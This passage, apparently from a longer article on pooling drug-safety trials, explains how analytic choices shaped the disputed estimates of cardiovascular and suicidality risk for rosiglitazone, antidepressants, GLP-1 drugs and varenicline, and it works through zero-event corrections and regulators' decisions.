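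| Friedrich and colleagues (2009) | Risk differences, 54 trials | p = 0.06 | p = 0.16 |
| Tian and colleagues (2009) | Exact method, 48 trials | Not significant | Not significant |

The disagreement in this table is easy to overstate, because nearly all the estimates pointed towards harm and they differed mostly in whether they fell just above or just below the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Such disagreement is expected when a result could lose its significance if a committee reclassified two heart attacks.

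Small choices about which events to count had similar effects. Sonal Singh and colleagues (2007) pooled four trials that lasted at least a year and found a relative risk of heart attack of 1.42 (p = 0.02). Friedrich and colleagues noticed that in three of the trials, Singh's team had counted slightly different events from Nissen and Wolski. Each choice was reasonable but raised the estimated risk. Applying Nissen and Wolski's rules, and counting only adjudicated events from the fourth trial, raised p to 0.07. Singh and Yoon Loke replied that the direction of the results mattered more than the exact p-values, which would always vary with the choice of trials.

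### Trials without events, worked through

Of the 54 trials that Friedrich and colleagues analysed, 16 recorded no heart attacks and 31 recorded no cardiovascular deaths. In an invented example of what analysts can do with such trials, one large trial has 2,000 people per arm, with 20 heart attacks on the drug and 8 on the comparator. Four small trials each have 400 people on the drug, 200 on the comparator and no heart attacks.

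The simplest option is to leave out the four small trials. The large trial alone gives an odds ratio of (20/1,980) ÷ (8/1,992), or 2.5.

Another option is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts in every small trial: the people with and without a heart attack in each arm. Each small trial then has an odds ratio of (0.5/400.5) ÷ (0.5/200.5), or 0.50. Because the drug arm has 400 people and the control arm 200, adding half a heart attack to each gives the drug arm half the rate. The analysis therefore treats a trial with no heart attacks as weak evidence that the drug halves the risk. Four such trials pull the pooled odds ratio down to 2.0 and make it non-significant.

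Analysts can avoid this by adding amounts proportional to the size of each arm, here 0.67 in the drug arm and 0.33 in the comparator arm. Each small trial then has an odds ratio of 1. The pooled result still moves towards no difference, but by less.

Risk differences need no correction. The difference is 0.6 percentage points in the large trial and zero in the small trials. The Mantel–Haenszel method weights each trial by the product of its arm sizes divided by their sum, which is 1,000 for the large trial and 133 for each small one. The weights add up to 1,533, so the pooled difference is 0.6 × 1,000 ÷ 1,533, or 0.39 percentage points.

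Exact methods use the probabilities of the possible outcomes directly, without assuming large numbers. One is the coin-toss test described earlier, which gives p = 0.036 for the large trial's split of 20 to 8. The small trials don't affect this test because they have no events to divide between the arms. Tian's method combines exact intervals for risk differences, so the small trials do affect its result.

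| Method | Pooled result | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Odds ratio 2.5 | 1.1 to 5.7 | 0.03 |
| Add 0.5 to each cell | Odds ratio 2.0 | 0.9 to 4.2 | 0.08 |
| Add amounts in proportion to arm size | Odds ratio 2.2 | 1.03 to 4.8 | 0.04 |
| Risk difference | 0.39 percentage points | 0.05 to 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Exact test of how the events split | Odds ratio 2.5 | 1.05 to 6.6 | 0.04 |

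Statisticians still disagree about whether to exclude trials without events. Böhning (2015) argues that analysts need not and should not exclude them if they use suitable tools, such as Mantel–Haenszel methods or a regression model for counts. *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* presents a newer exact method that drops trials with no events in either arm, and formally justifies doing so. Singh and Loke worried about a more practical problem, that a report with no heart attacks may mean either that none occurred or that nobody recorded them.

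The 0.5 correction is the hardest to defend for rosiglitazone because many trials had far more people on the drug than on the comparator. Friedrich and colleagues made a related criticism of Diamond's reanalysis, saying its methods were biased towards no effect when events are very rare.

Their own risk differences are harder to dismiss, though the added trials probably didn't cause the loss of significance. In the example, adding the four small trials shrinks the risk difference and its interval by the same proportion, so the p-value doesn't change. Rücker and Schumacher's risk difference for the original 42 trials also had an interval that reached zero. Switching from odds ratios to risk differences therefore seems to matter more than adding the trials without events.

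Uneven dropout may have made the drug look worse. *Bayesian Random-Effects Meta-Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* (2026) describes 54 rosiglitazone trials presented to the FDA in 2010. In 66% of them, the comparator group had a higher dropout rate than the rosiglitazone group. If investigators stopped recording events when people left, they followed the rosiglitazone patients for longer and had more time to observe heart attacks. Correcting for this would require a hazard ratio calculated from patient records.

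### RECORD

RECORD was supposed to settle the question. European regulators asked for the trial when they approved the drug in 2000, and GSK began it in 2001. Investigators at more than 300 centres in 25 countries enrolled 4,447 people whose diabetes was not under control on metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone to their existing drug, and half took metformin and a sulfonylurea together. The main outcome was cardiovascular death or hospital admission for any cardiovascular cause. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that rosiglitazone was not worse than the alternative by more than a set margin.

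GSK published interim results soon after Nissen and Wolski's paper came out. About 2.5% of people had events each year, compared with the 11% the planners had expected, according to touchENDOCRINOLOGY's *The Blow Up*. When Friedrich and colleagues added the interim data to the original pool, the odds ratio for heart attack fell only slightly, from 1.43 to 1.35 (1.04 to 1.75). The odds ratio for cardiovascular death fell from 1.64 to 1.08 (0.78 to 1.51).

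*Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the final results, after an average of five and a half years of follow-up. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for the main outcome and 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) for heart attack.

RECORD therefore met its aim, but it provided little evidence about heart attacks. The width of the interval implies that there were only about 120 of them. With so few, the trial had roughly a 50% chance of detecting a real increase of 43%, and about a 27% chance of detecting one of 28%. The interval includes both figures, as well as no increase.

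The main outcome is also hard to interpret because it included heart failure. At the interim analysis, 47 people on rosiglitazone had heart failure, compared with 22 on the other drugs. If the total was the same in both groups, other cardiovascular events must have been rarer on rosiglitazone. This could be chance, or the drug may have prevented some of them. Doctors may also have treated the two groups or reported their events differently, because RECORD was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug.

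A committee adjudicated the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, but it could only judge the cases that reached it. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer who went through case records in 2010, argued that the trial had mishandled some cases in ways that favoured rosiglitazone. Bias could also have worked against rosiglitazone. The trial continued into 2008, and doctors who had read about Nissen and Wolski's result might have looked harder for heart attacks in patients taking the drug.

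The FDA had GSK commission a second review from the Duke Clinical Research Institute. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) applied both RECORD's original definitions and new ones that the FDA was drafting. Under the original definitions, the hazard ratio for heart attack was 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59), almost the same as before. In its briefing for a 2013 advisory meeting, quoted on an NEJM blog (2013), the FDA noted slightly more heart attacks and slightly fewer strokes on rosiglitazone, but neither difference was significant.

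Nissen did not believe that readjudication could make the trial reliable. The Duke review answered the charge that the first committee had misclassified cases. But Duke Health acknowledged that its team used "essentially the same raw data", so the team could not find events that unblinded doctors had never reported.

Nissen and Wolski updated their own analysis in 2010, with 56 trials and 35,531 patients. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that they found a significant increase in heart attacks, 28% with the RECORD trial included and 39% without it, and no increase in cardiovascular deaths.

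### The shared patient data

GSK opened a platform for sharing participants' records in 2013, six years after Nissen and Wolski had urged it to release them. A Yale group that included Joseph Ross, who had led the analysis of Merck's litigation files, used the platform to pool the rosiglitazone trials. For *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) had individual participant data from 33 eligible trials with 21,156 patients. They also had individual data from RECORD, which they analyzed separately because it included observational follow-up, and they added summary data from over 100 other trials.

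| Outcome | Odds ratio, 33 trials with patient data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four outcomes below | 1.33 | 1.09 to 1.61 |
| Heart attack | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
| Heart failure | 1.54 | 1.14 to 2.09 |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.15 | 0.55 to 2.41 |
| Death from other causes | 1.18 | 0.60 to 2.30 |

Their estimates for heart attack ranged from 1.07 to 1.30 depending on the method and the trials. The only clearly significant one, 1.30 (1.02 to 1.67), came from applying Peto's method to the patient data, the closest match to the 2007 analysis. Adding the trials with only summary data lowered the main estimate from 1.17 to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). This implies an odds ratio of about 0.9 in the added trials alone, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. Those trials were mostly small, with a high or unclear risk of bias, and had only 83 heart attacks in total.

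For 29 of the trials, the team could compare the patient records with the summary counts that earlier meta-analyses had used. The records showed more heart attacks than the summary counts in 26 trials and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. Wallach and colleagues concluded that analysts may need individual records to classify adverse events accurately.

Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. In trials with both kinds of data, the pooled estimates were similar whichever kind the team used. The extra heart attacks may also reflect a broader definition. The team searched the records for diagnostic terms at two levels of a standard medical dictionary, the higher of which groups related diagnoses. In RECORD this search counted 325 heart attacks, nearly three times the number that the trial's published interval implies. Some of these may be real events that the committee missed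 or rejected, but it's hard to believe that most are.

The records were also incomplete for deaths. After readers questioned the counts, Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021), in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*, acknowledged that they had undercounted deaths in four trials, including ADOPT. GSK's full report on ADOPT listed 96 deaths, more than the 60 the team had found in all 33 trials. The team thought the most likely reason was that the ADOPT death file they received was incomplete, perhaps because GSK had removed information that could identify patients. They had no such file for the other three trials, so they had to search the adverse event records for fatal outcomes, which the trials had coded in different ways.

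They could not check what had gone wrong. The platform let them analyze the records only on a remote server, and their access ended around the time they submitted the article, while GSK was moving its data to another platform. They now recommend that researchers keep access to the original files for a reasonable period after publication, such as five years, and compare their counts of deaths with those in published reports.

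The correction for trials without events also affected the estimates for death. Across all 136 trials, Wallach and colleagues found no association with cardiovascular death, with an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.74 to 1.33). This analysis included trials with no deaths and added 0.5 to their cells. The odds ratio was 1.12 without those trials, and 1.08 when they were included with a correction based on arm size. The exact 1.00 is therefore partly a result of the correction, but all of the intervals are wide, so none of these estimates is evidence of harm.

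### What the evidence supports

The evidence that rosiglitazone causes heart failure is strong. The four long trials that Singh pooled gave a relative risk of 2.09 (1.52 to 2.88), RECORD found about twice as many cases on rosiglitazone, and the patient data from the other trials also showed an increase. The drug makes people retain fluid, which is a known mechanism for heart failure, and GSK accepted this. In Wallach and colleagues' counts for RECORD, 119 of 2,226 people on rosiglitazone had heart failure, compared with 61 of 2,232 on other drugs, or one extra case for every 38 people on rosiglitazone during the trial. Pooling was not needed to discover this harm, because the FDA had warned of heart failure in 2001, six years before Nissen and Wolski's paper.

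Rosiglitazone seems more likely than not to raise the risk of heart attack modestly, but the evidence doesn't rule out no effect. GSK's pool, the FDA's, both of Nissen and Wolski's, RECORD and the shared patient data all gave estimates of increased risk, though most of them draw on the same trials and so aren't independent confirmations. The original estimate of a 43% increase now looks too high, and an increase of 10% to 30% would fit most of the later results. For patients with a 2% yearly risk of heart attack, a 15% increase would mean about one extra heart attack a year for every 330 people treated.

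Observational studies also suggest that rosiglitazone is harmful, but they have a comparator problem much like the one with naproxen. Loke and colleagues pooled 16 of them, covering more than 800,000 people who took either rosiglitazone or pioglitazone, a similar drug. A blog of the NEJM (2011) reports that the odds of a heart attack were 16% higher on rosiglitazone (7% to 24%) and the odds of death 14% higher (9% to 20%). *Demonization of rosiglitazone* (2011), a letter in The BMJ, replied that pioglitazone might protect the heart, and cited trial evidence that it reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths in high-risk patients. Either way, a patient choosing between the two would have had good reason to take pioglitazone.

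The randomized trials don't show that rosiglitazone increases deaths. The 2007 estimate for cardiovascular death was imprecise, and it fell close to 1 once RECORD was included. The records from the shared trials are too incomplete to add much.

### What regulators did

American and European regulators had much the same evidence but reached different decisions. Both strengthened their warnings about heart risks in 2007, but in 2010 the European Medicines Agency suspended sales of rosiglitazone, while the FDA kept it available under restrictions. By 2011, American patients could get it only through specialty mail-order pharmacies, under a safety programme. The FDA withdrew these restrictions in 2013, after the Duke review of RECORD, but by then few doctors were prescribing the drug.

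Europe's decision is easier to defend, I think one could say, on the balance of harms than on proof that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks.

Doctors had alternatives, including pioglitazone, and no trial had shown that rosiglitazone's control of blood sugar reduced heart attacks or deaths. When the FDA lifted its restrictions, it relied heavily on RECORD, which was too small to rule out a sizeable increase in heart attacks.

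The dispute had a larger effect on other diabetes drugs. In 2008 the FDA issued guidance asking sponsors to measure cardiovascular risk before approval. A sponsor had to show that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of a composite of major cardiovascular events was below 1.8. If the upper limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could require another trial after approval. For a drug with no effect on the heart, a sponsor needs about 91 events to have an 80% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8, and about 456 to exclude 1.3. RECORD's result for heart attacks, with an upper limit of 1.63, would have met only the 1.8 threshold.

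The guidance also told sponsors to design their earlier trials so that a later meta-analysis could combine them, and to have an independent committee adjudicate cardiovascular events without knowing which patients were on the drug. Nissen and Wolski had neither of these advantages in their 2007 meta-analysis.

The resulting trials were large and expensive, and they produced an unexpected benefit. AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk* reports that in 2015, a safety trial of an SGLT2 inhibitor, one of a new class of diabetes drugs, found that the drug improved heart failure outcomes. Manufacturers then began testing SGLT2 inhibitors as treatments for heart failure.

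In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement without fixed limits on the risk ratio. It proposed instead that each new drug have at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment before approval, with at least 1,500 people treated for a year and 500 for two years. At least 600 participants would already have cardiovascular disease. The FDA made the change because none of the trials run under the old guidance had found an increase in heart attacks or other ischemic events, although one, of the drug saxagliptin, had found more hospital admissions for heart failure.

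## Antidepressants and GLP-1 drugs: a regulator pools trials from several companies

Merck and GSK each held most of the trial records for their own drug, so an analyst needed only one company's cooperation to pool them. When competing companies sell similar drugs, no single company has enough data to show whether the whole class does harm. The FDA has pooled trials across companies for several classes of drug. In 2004 it found that antidepressants roughly doubled the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In January 2026 it announced that it had found no increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour with GLP-1 drugs.

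Both analyses concern suicidality, the FDA's term for suicidal thoughts, preparations and attempts. Depression itself causes suicidal thoughts, so a single case can't show that an antidepressant is harmful, just as one heart attack can't show that a painkiller is.

The FDA first considered whether antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behavior in 1991, because of concern about fluoxetine (Prozac). Its maker, Eli Lilly, pooled its own trials and found no sign of an increase, according to the FDA's 2006 briefing for its advisers, and most of the advisers at the 1991 meeting saw no clear evidence of a risk. Trials of paroxetine in young people raised the question again in 2003. GSK's settlement with New York concerned the same drug and age group. The FDA then asked the makers of nine antidepressants to search their trials in children and adolescents.

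### Events with incompatible labels

The companies' answers were hard to combine. In one trial, staff had recorded events that looked suicidal as "emotional lability". Elsewhere, a girl who had slapped herself in the face was counted as having attempted suicide. Together the companies reported 114 possibly suicidal events and classed most as suicide attempts, but had no shared definition of an attempt.

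The FDA decided that it could not rely on these labels and commissioned researchers at Columbia University to reclassify the events. The researchers first widened the search to all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events, which produced 427 events. The wider search could catch suicidal events that a company had filed under another name. It also included many events unrelated to suicide, so the raters could not assume that every case was suicidal.

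The companies wrote a short account of each event from the trial records. The FDA then removed the drug's name, the sponsor, the patient's diagnosis, the trial arm and any other medicines, and the Columbia team removed the companies' original labels. Nine outside experts on suicide rated the events, with three independently judging each one. They classified an event as a suicide attempt only if it involved self-injury and at least some intent to die, which they could infer from the circumstances if the patient had not stated it.

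All three raters agreed on 366 of the 427 events (86%), and they settled the rest by discussion. Four FDA reviewers who were not suicide specialists then rated a sample weighted towards difficult cases and matched the experts 89% of the time.

The companies had counted 78 young people with suicide attempts, and the experts counted 34. But the experts also found 26 people with possibly suicidal events that the companies had called something else. In one case, a company had recorded "exacerbation of major depressive disorder" for an 11-year-old who had threatened to harm himself with a knife and gone to hospital.

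With better labels, the estimated relative risk in the depression trials fell and its confidence interval narrowed. Random labelling errors usually pull a relative risk towards 1, so correcting them would usually raise the estimate. The companies' errors were therefore probably uneven between the drug and placebo arms, though that could have happened by chance. Blinding the raters could not improve the original records, because trial staff had mostly written down what patients happened to mention and had not asked everyone about suicidal thoughts.

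### The result in children and adolescents

Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin of the FDA published the analysis in 2006 as *Suicidality in pediatric patients treated with antidepressant drugs*. It covered 24 trials, all but two of them sponsored by companies, with a total of 4,582 participants (Leon 2008, slides on the FDA's meetings). The relative risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98). These occurred in about 4% of participants on the drugs and about 2% of those on placebo, which is about one extra case for every 50 young people treated. No participant died by suicide.

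Only one of the 24 trials, the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), had found a statistically significant result on its own, with a relative risk of 4.62 (1.02 to 20.92). TADS was a publicly funded trial of fluoxetine and talking therapy. Four trials had no events and so did not contribute to the calculation.

TADS also shows how much the counting rule can matter. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, compare two publications from the trial. The first covered the 12 weeks of randomized treatment, when 10 of 109 people on fluoxetine had suicidal events, compared with 3 of 112 on placebo, a ratio of about 3.4. The second covered 36 weeks and counted everyone in their original arm, which gave 16 people in the fluoxetine arm and 12 in the placebo arm, a ratio of about 1.4. But 9 of those 12 were taking an antidepressant like fluoxetine when the event happened,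 because placebo had not helped them. Counting everyone by original arm hid a harm in TADS because so many people in the placebo arm had switched to the drug, whereas in Merck's Alzheimer's trials, counting only events on treatment could hide one.

A harder objection is that antidepressants could increase reports of suicidal thoughts without increasing suicidality. Patients with side effects see their doctors more often and have more chances to mention such thoughts, and patients whose depression is lifting may talk about them for the first time.

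One way to avoid this problem is to use the questionnaires that trials give to every participant. Robert Gibbons and colleagues did this for trials of fluoxetine and found no increased risk in young people. Spielmans and colleagues reply that the questionnaires are too crude to detect it. They point to GSK's own blinded review of paroxetine in young people, which found suicidal events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% of those on placebo, even though the questionnaire items on suicide showed no difference. The mismatch could mean that the questionnaires miss real events, or that patients on the drug are more likely to report them. The trials in adults gave the FDA a better way to choose between these explanations.

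### Nearly 100,000 adults

FDA staff pooled 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009). They had asked eight companies for patient-level data from all their trials of 12 products, whatever illness was treated. Most of the trials were unpublished, and the published ones seldom reported suicidality.

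The FDA specified the search terms, the categories and the rating procedure, but had the sponsors collect and classify the events because there were so many participants. Each sponsor had three trained raters judge the events without knowing who had taken the drug. The FDA then checked the lists of events that the sponsors had discarded as irrelevant.

The FDA could also check whether a sponsor had left out a trial. Federal law requires a company to submit a study to the agency in advance if the study will test an unlicensed drug on people in the US or support a new commercial use of a licensed one. The FDA so already had a record of virtually every company trial in the country, often with results. Each sponsor had to list all its known trials and give reasons for any it wanted to exclude, and the FDA compared the lists with its own files. Jüni and colleagues had no such power when they pooled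 the rofecoxib trials.

For all adults together, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02), which leans towards protection. Events were very rare in trials for non-psychiatric conditions, so Stone and colleagues concentrated on the 295 trials in psychiatric patients. There the result depended heavily on age:

| Age | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Odds ratio, thoughts or behaviour | Odds ratio, behaviour only |
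|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 64 of 4,780 | 21 of 2,621 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09) |
| 25 to 64 | 238 of 41,331 | 152 of 22,126 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 1.03 (0.68 to 1.58) |
| 65 and over | 12 of 3,907 | 24 of 2,397 | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.58) |

Among under-25s, this comes to about one extra person with suicidal thoughts or behaviour for every 190 treated. The striking bottom-right figure comes from only one person on a drug and seven on placebo.

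This subgroup result deserves less suspicion than most, because the FDA had planned to look at young adults next if adults as a whole showed no increase. It made that plan because the children's trials had already suggested a risk in younger patients. In an analysis it added afterwards, the FDA treated age as a continuous variable and found that the odds ratio fell by 2.6% with each year of age (p = 0.0001).

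The age pattern is also the best reply to the objection that the drugs merely made patients more talkative. Talkativeness would not easily explain why the effect appears at 20 and reverses at 70, or why it is larger for reports of suicidal acts than for reports of suicidal thoughts. Stone and colleagues suggest that antidepressants have two separate effects, relieving depression in many patients and provoking suicidal thoughts or acts in a few. If so, people with less depression to relieve should fare worse on the drugs. Among the under-25s, the odds ratio for suicidal behaviour was higher in those with psychiatric disorders other than depression (4.82, 1.08 to 21.4) than in those with major depression (1.36, 0.47 to 3.96), though both estimates are very imprecise.

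Even this pool could not show whether antidepressants change the risk of dying by suicide. Eight people died by suicide, six on antidepressants and two on placebo, for an odds ratio of 2.13 (0.41 to 10.99). The trials followed people for only about eight weeks on average, and sponsors rarely enrol patients at high risk of suicide in placebo-controlled trials. The FDA's outcome is therefore a proxy for suicide, and about 70% of the adults who had this outcome had suicidal thoughts but took no action.

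### The dispute over the warning

The FDA announced a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in October 2004. Its advisers later voted 6 to 2 to warn about young adults too, provided the label also described untreated depression as a risk for suicide. The agency extended the warning to young adults in 2007. Wayne Goodman, who chaired the advisory committee, wrote with Storch in a 2020 commentary, also titled *Duty to Warn*, that the warning was meant to have doctors watch young patients more closely in the first weeks of treatment, not to stop them prescribing.

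Critics argue that the warning had the opposite of its intended effect. In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of the warning's effects and judged 11 of them rigorous enough to use. The only one that measured monitoring found no increase. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide then rose.

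These studies compare a population before and after the warning, with no control arm, and many other things may have changed over that time. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reported that antidepressant use fell while suicide attempts among the young rose, though completed suicides did not change. Spielmans and colleagues object that antidepressant use moved by less than one percentage point, and that the study used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts. Fewer prescriptions for such drugs would be unlikely to lead to more poisonings with them.

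Spielmans and colleagues are less convincing when they criticize an influential 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues, which linked a rise in American youth suicides from 2003 to 2004 to the fall in antidepressant prescribing. They argue that the boxed warning came too late in 2004 to explain that year's rise, but the FDA had issued public advisories in 2003, so doctors could have become more cautious before then. Their stronger argument is that the suicide rate hardly changed in 2005, when the study's reasoning implied a further increase.

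The evidence that antidepressants raise short-term suicidality in young people comes from randomized trials and is much stronger than the evidence that the warning raised suicides. Even if the warning was accurate, it may have done harm if it led doctors to leave serious depression untreated. Goodman and Storch defend the warning but accept that prescriptions fell substantially after it, and they think the benefits of treatment greatly outweigh the risks for most young patients.

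Whether antidepressants raise the risk of suicide is still disputed. In October 2026, Dawson and Pies wrote in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the evidence points to a protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicide among the young. That month Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning for antidepressant leaflets and a card for the medicine box, and said it did not want to discourage people from taking the drugs.

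### GLP-1 drugs

The FDA later required Columbia's classification for other drug classes, including epilepsy drugs. *Suicidality and divalproex sodium* describes how Abbott followed the agency's instructions to search 14 trials of its epilepsy drug, with 2,319 participants, and supplied the data for a larger FDA pool. A company could thus prepare its own trial data in a form that could be combined with other companies' data.

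The FDA put a warning on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs before looking for evidence that they caused the harm. When it approved Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound for weight loss, their labels warned of suicidal thoughts and behaviour because of reports about older, unrelated weight-loss medicines. GLP-1 drugs approved for diabetes carried no such warning, even those with the same active ingredient.

Reports from patients and doctors then seemed to support the concern. Reuters counted 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the FDA's database between 2010 and 2023 among people taking these or similar drugs, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. Such reports have no comparison group, but they led the FDA to open an investigation in July 2023.

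The FDA's first review of the GLP-1 trials found no association with suicidality, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The agency therefore pooled trials from the companies' development programmes. According to its announcement of January 13, 2026, the pool included 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 took a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 took placebo. The agency found no increase in suicidality, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis, and asked the makers to remove the warning from the three labels.

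The announcement does not include a relative risk, a confidence interval or the number of events, so a reader cannot tell how large an increase the FDA has ruled out. With arms of these sizes and events split exactly as chance would predict, Peto's method gives an odds ratio of 1 with an upper limit that depends on the total:

| Events in the whole pool | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
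| 30 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1.3 |

With 30 events, a doubling of the risk would still be compatible with the data.

The FDA also compared insurance records for 1.16 million people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug and 1.08 million who started an SGLT2 inhibitor. It found no increase in intentional self-harm, including among those who also had obesity. The study is large enough to pick up rarer and more serious events, but doctors chose who got which drug. Everyone in it also had diabetes, whereas the warning was on drugs for weight loss.

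Dropping the warning still seems reasonable. It was originally based on an analogy with other medicines, and neither the trials nor the insurance records supported it. Publishing the interval would let outsiders judge how firmly the FDA can say there is no increased risk.

### One drug within a class

A class-wide pool answers a question about the average drug, and a patient takes only one. For antidepressants, the FDA published results for each drug, and they vary a good deal:

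| Drug | Relative risk in children and adolescents (Hammad and colleagues) | Odds ratio in adults with psychiatric disorders (Stone and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram | 1.37 (0.53 to 3.50) | 2.11 (0.90 to 4.94) |
| Fluoxetine | 1.52 (0.75 to 3.09) | 0.71 (0.52 to 0.99) |
| Paroxetine | 2.65 (1.00 to 7.02) | 0.93 (0.62 to 1.42) |
| Sertraline | 1.48 (0.42 to 5.24) | 0.51 (0.29 to 0.91) |
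| Venlafaxine | 4.97 (1.09 to 22.72) | 0.71 (0.44 to 1.16) |

All of these except venlafaxine are SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant. The adult pool included six SSRIs, with an average odds ratio of 0.86 (0.69 to 1.06). If all six had the same effect, Q, the measure of spread used to calculate I-squared, should be about 5. Calculated from the published intervals, Q is about 14.5, which gives an I-squared of roughly 65%. A Q that high would occur by chance about once in 80 times. Escitalopram, which is chemically one half of citalopram, had a similarly high odds ratio of 2.44 (0.90 to 6.63), so citalopram's result seems a little less likely to be due to chance. Medical News Today's report on the analysis quoted the view that the risk "varies greatly between individual drugs".

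That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Venlafaxine had the highest estimate in children and one below 1 in adults, while citalopram had the lowest in children and one of the highest in adults. If some of these drugs were consistently more dangerous than others, the estimates for children and adults should agree better. Age may change the ranking, but with so few events per drug, the differences could also be due to chance. Stone and colleagues found some indication of differences among SSRIs but little evidence of differences across antidepressants generally.

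There is a good argument for warning about the whole class in this situation. In children, only venlafaxine's confidence interval clearly excluded 1. If the FDA had put a warning on that drug alone, doctors might have switched patients to drugs that looked safer mainly because their makers had run smaller trials. In 2003, Britain advised against newer antidepressants for depressed young people but made an exception for fluoxetine, because its benefits seemed to outweigh its risks.

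The FDA lifted the warning from GLP-1 products with three different active ingredients, but its announcement gives no results by drug. If one drug doubled the risk but contributed only a tenth of the statistical weight, and the others had no effect, the pooled ratio would be about 1.07.

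## Varenicline and ezetimibe: alarms that later evidence did not bear out

In 2011 Sonal Singh, who had earlier pooled the long rosiglitazone trials, reported with colleagues that the stop-smoking drug varenicline raised the odds of serious cardiovascular events by 72%. In 2008 a single trial had found more cancers among people taking the cholesterol drug ezetimibe. Later trials did not confirm either harm, though they tested the ezetimibe finding much more rigorously than the varenicline one.

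### Two pools of the varenicline trials

Varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix or Champix, partly activates a brain receptor that nicotine also acts on. This eases withdrawal and makes smoking less rewarding.

Singh's team pooled 14 double-blind trials with 8,216 participants. They counted a broad set of events, including heart attacks, strokes, angina, irregular heartbeats and heart failure. Of 4,908 people on varenicline, 52 had such an event, compared with 27 of 3,308 on placebo. The odds ratio by Peto's method was 1.72 (1.09 to 2.71).

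A year later, Prochaska and Hilton (2012), in *Risk of cardiovascular serious adverse events associated with varenicline use*, pooled 22 trials with 9,232 participants. They used the same set of events but counted only those that occurred during treatment or within 30 days of stopping it. There were 34 events among 5,431 people on varenicline and 18 among 3,801 on placebo. The risk difference, their main measure, was 0.27 percentage points (−0.10 to 0.63, p = 0.15), which they called neither clinically nor statistically significant.

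### What an odds ratio of 1.72 means for 1,000 users

To convert an odds ratio into numbers of patients, we need to know how often the event happens without the drug. In Singh's pool the placebo rate was 8.2 per 1,000, which is odds of 27 to 3,281, or 0.0082. Multiplying by 1.72 gives odds of 0.0142, or a rate of 14.0 per 1,000. The drug would cause about 6 extra events per 1,000 users, with a confidence interval from just under 1 to 14.

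That average hides a large difference between trials. One trial enrolled 714 smokers with stable heart disease and supplied about 20 of the 27 events on placebo. The same odds ratio means very different things for its participants and for everyone else:

| Participants | Events per 1,000 on placebo | Events per 1,000 at an odds ratio of 1.72 | Extra events per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with stable heart disease, over a year | 56 | 92 | 36 |
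| Singh's whole pool | 8.2 | 14.0 | 5.8 |
| The other 13 trials | 2.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

Singh's team published an estimate of one extra event a year for every 28 users. That figure is right for smokers with heart disease, but most people in the trials were at far lower risk.

Prochaska and Hilton prefer the risk difference because a ratio has no units and can make a tiny risk sound alarming. But an absolute difference can make a large relative increase sound small. The upper limit of their interval, 6.3 extra events per 1,000, would more than double the placebo rate of 4.7 per 1,000.

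### Why the pools disagreed

| Trials | Events counted | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's 14 | Whole trial | Peto odds ratio | 1.72 (1.09 to 2.71) |
| Prochaska and Hilton's 22 | Whole trial | Risk difference per 1,000 | 4.7 (0.4 to 9.1) |
| Prochaska and Hilton's 22 | Treatment plus 30 days | Risk difference per 1,000 | 2.7 (−1.0 to 6.3) |
| The 14 of those 22 with any events | Treatment plus 30 days | Peto odds ratio | 1.58 (0.90 to 2.76) |
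| The same 14 | Treatment plus 30 days | Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio | 1.41 (0.82 to 2.42) |

The second and third rows differ only in the time window, and the increase is significant with the longer window but not the shorter one. The window therefore mattered more than the choice of measure or whether the eight trials without events were included, as they are in the risk difference but not in the odds ratios.

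The shorter window made sense. Half of a dose of varenicline leaves the body in about a day, so Prochaska and Hilton expected any direct effect to end within a week of stopping the drug. They also noted that in nearly all of the trials Singh pooled, more people had dropped out of the placebo arm than the varenicline arm, so investigators were more likely to miss later events in the placebo arm.

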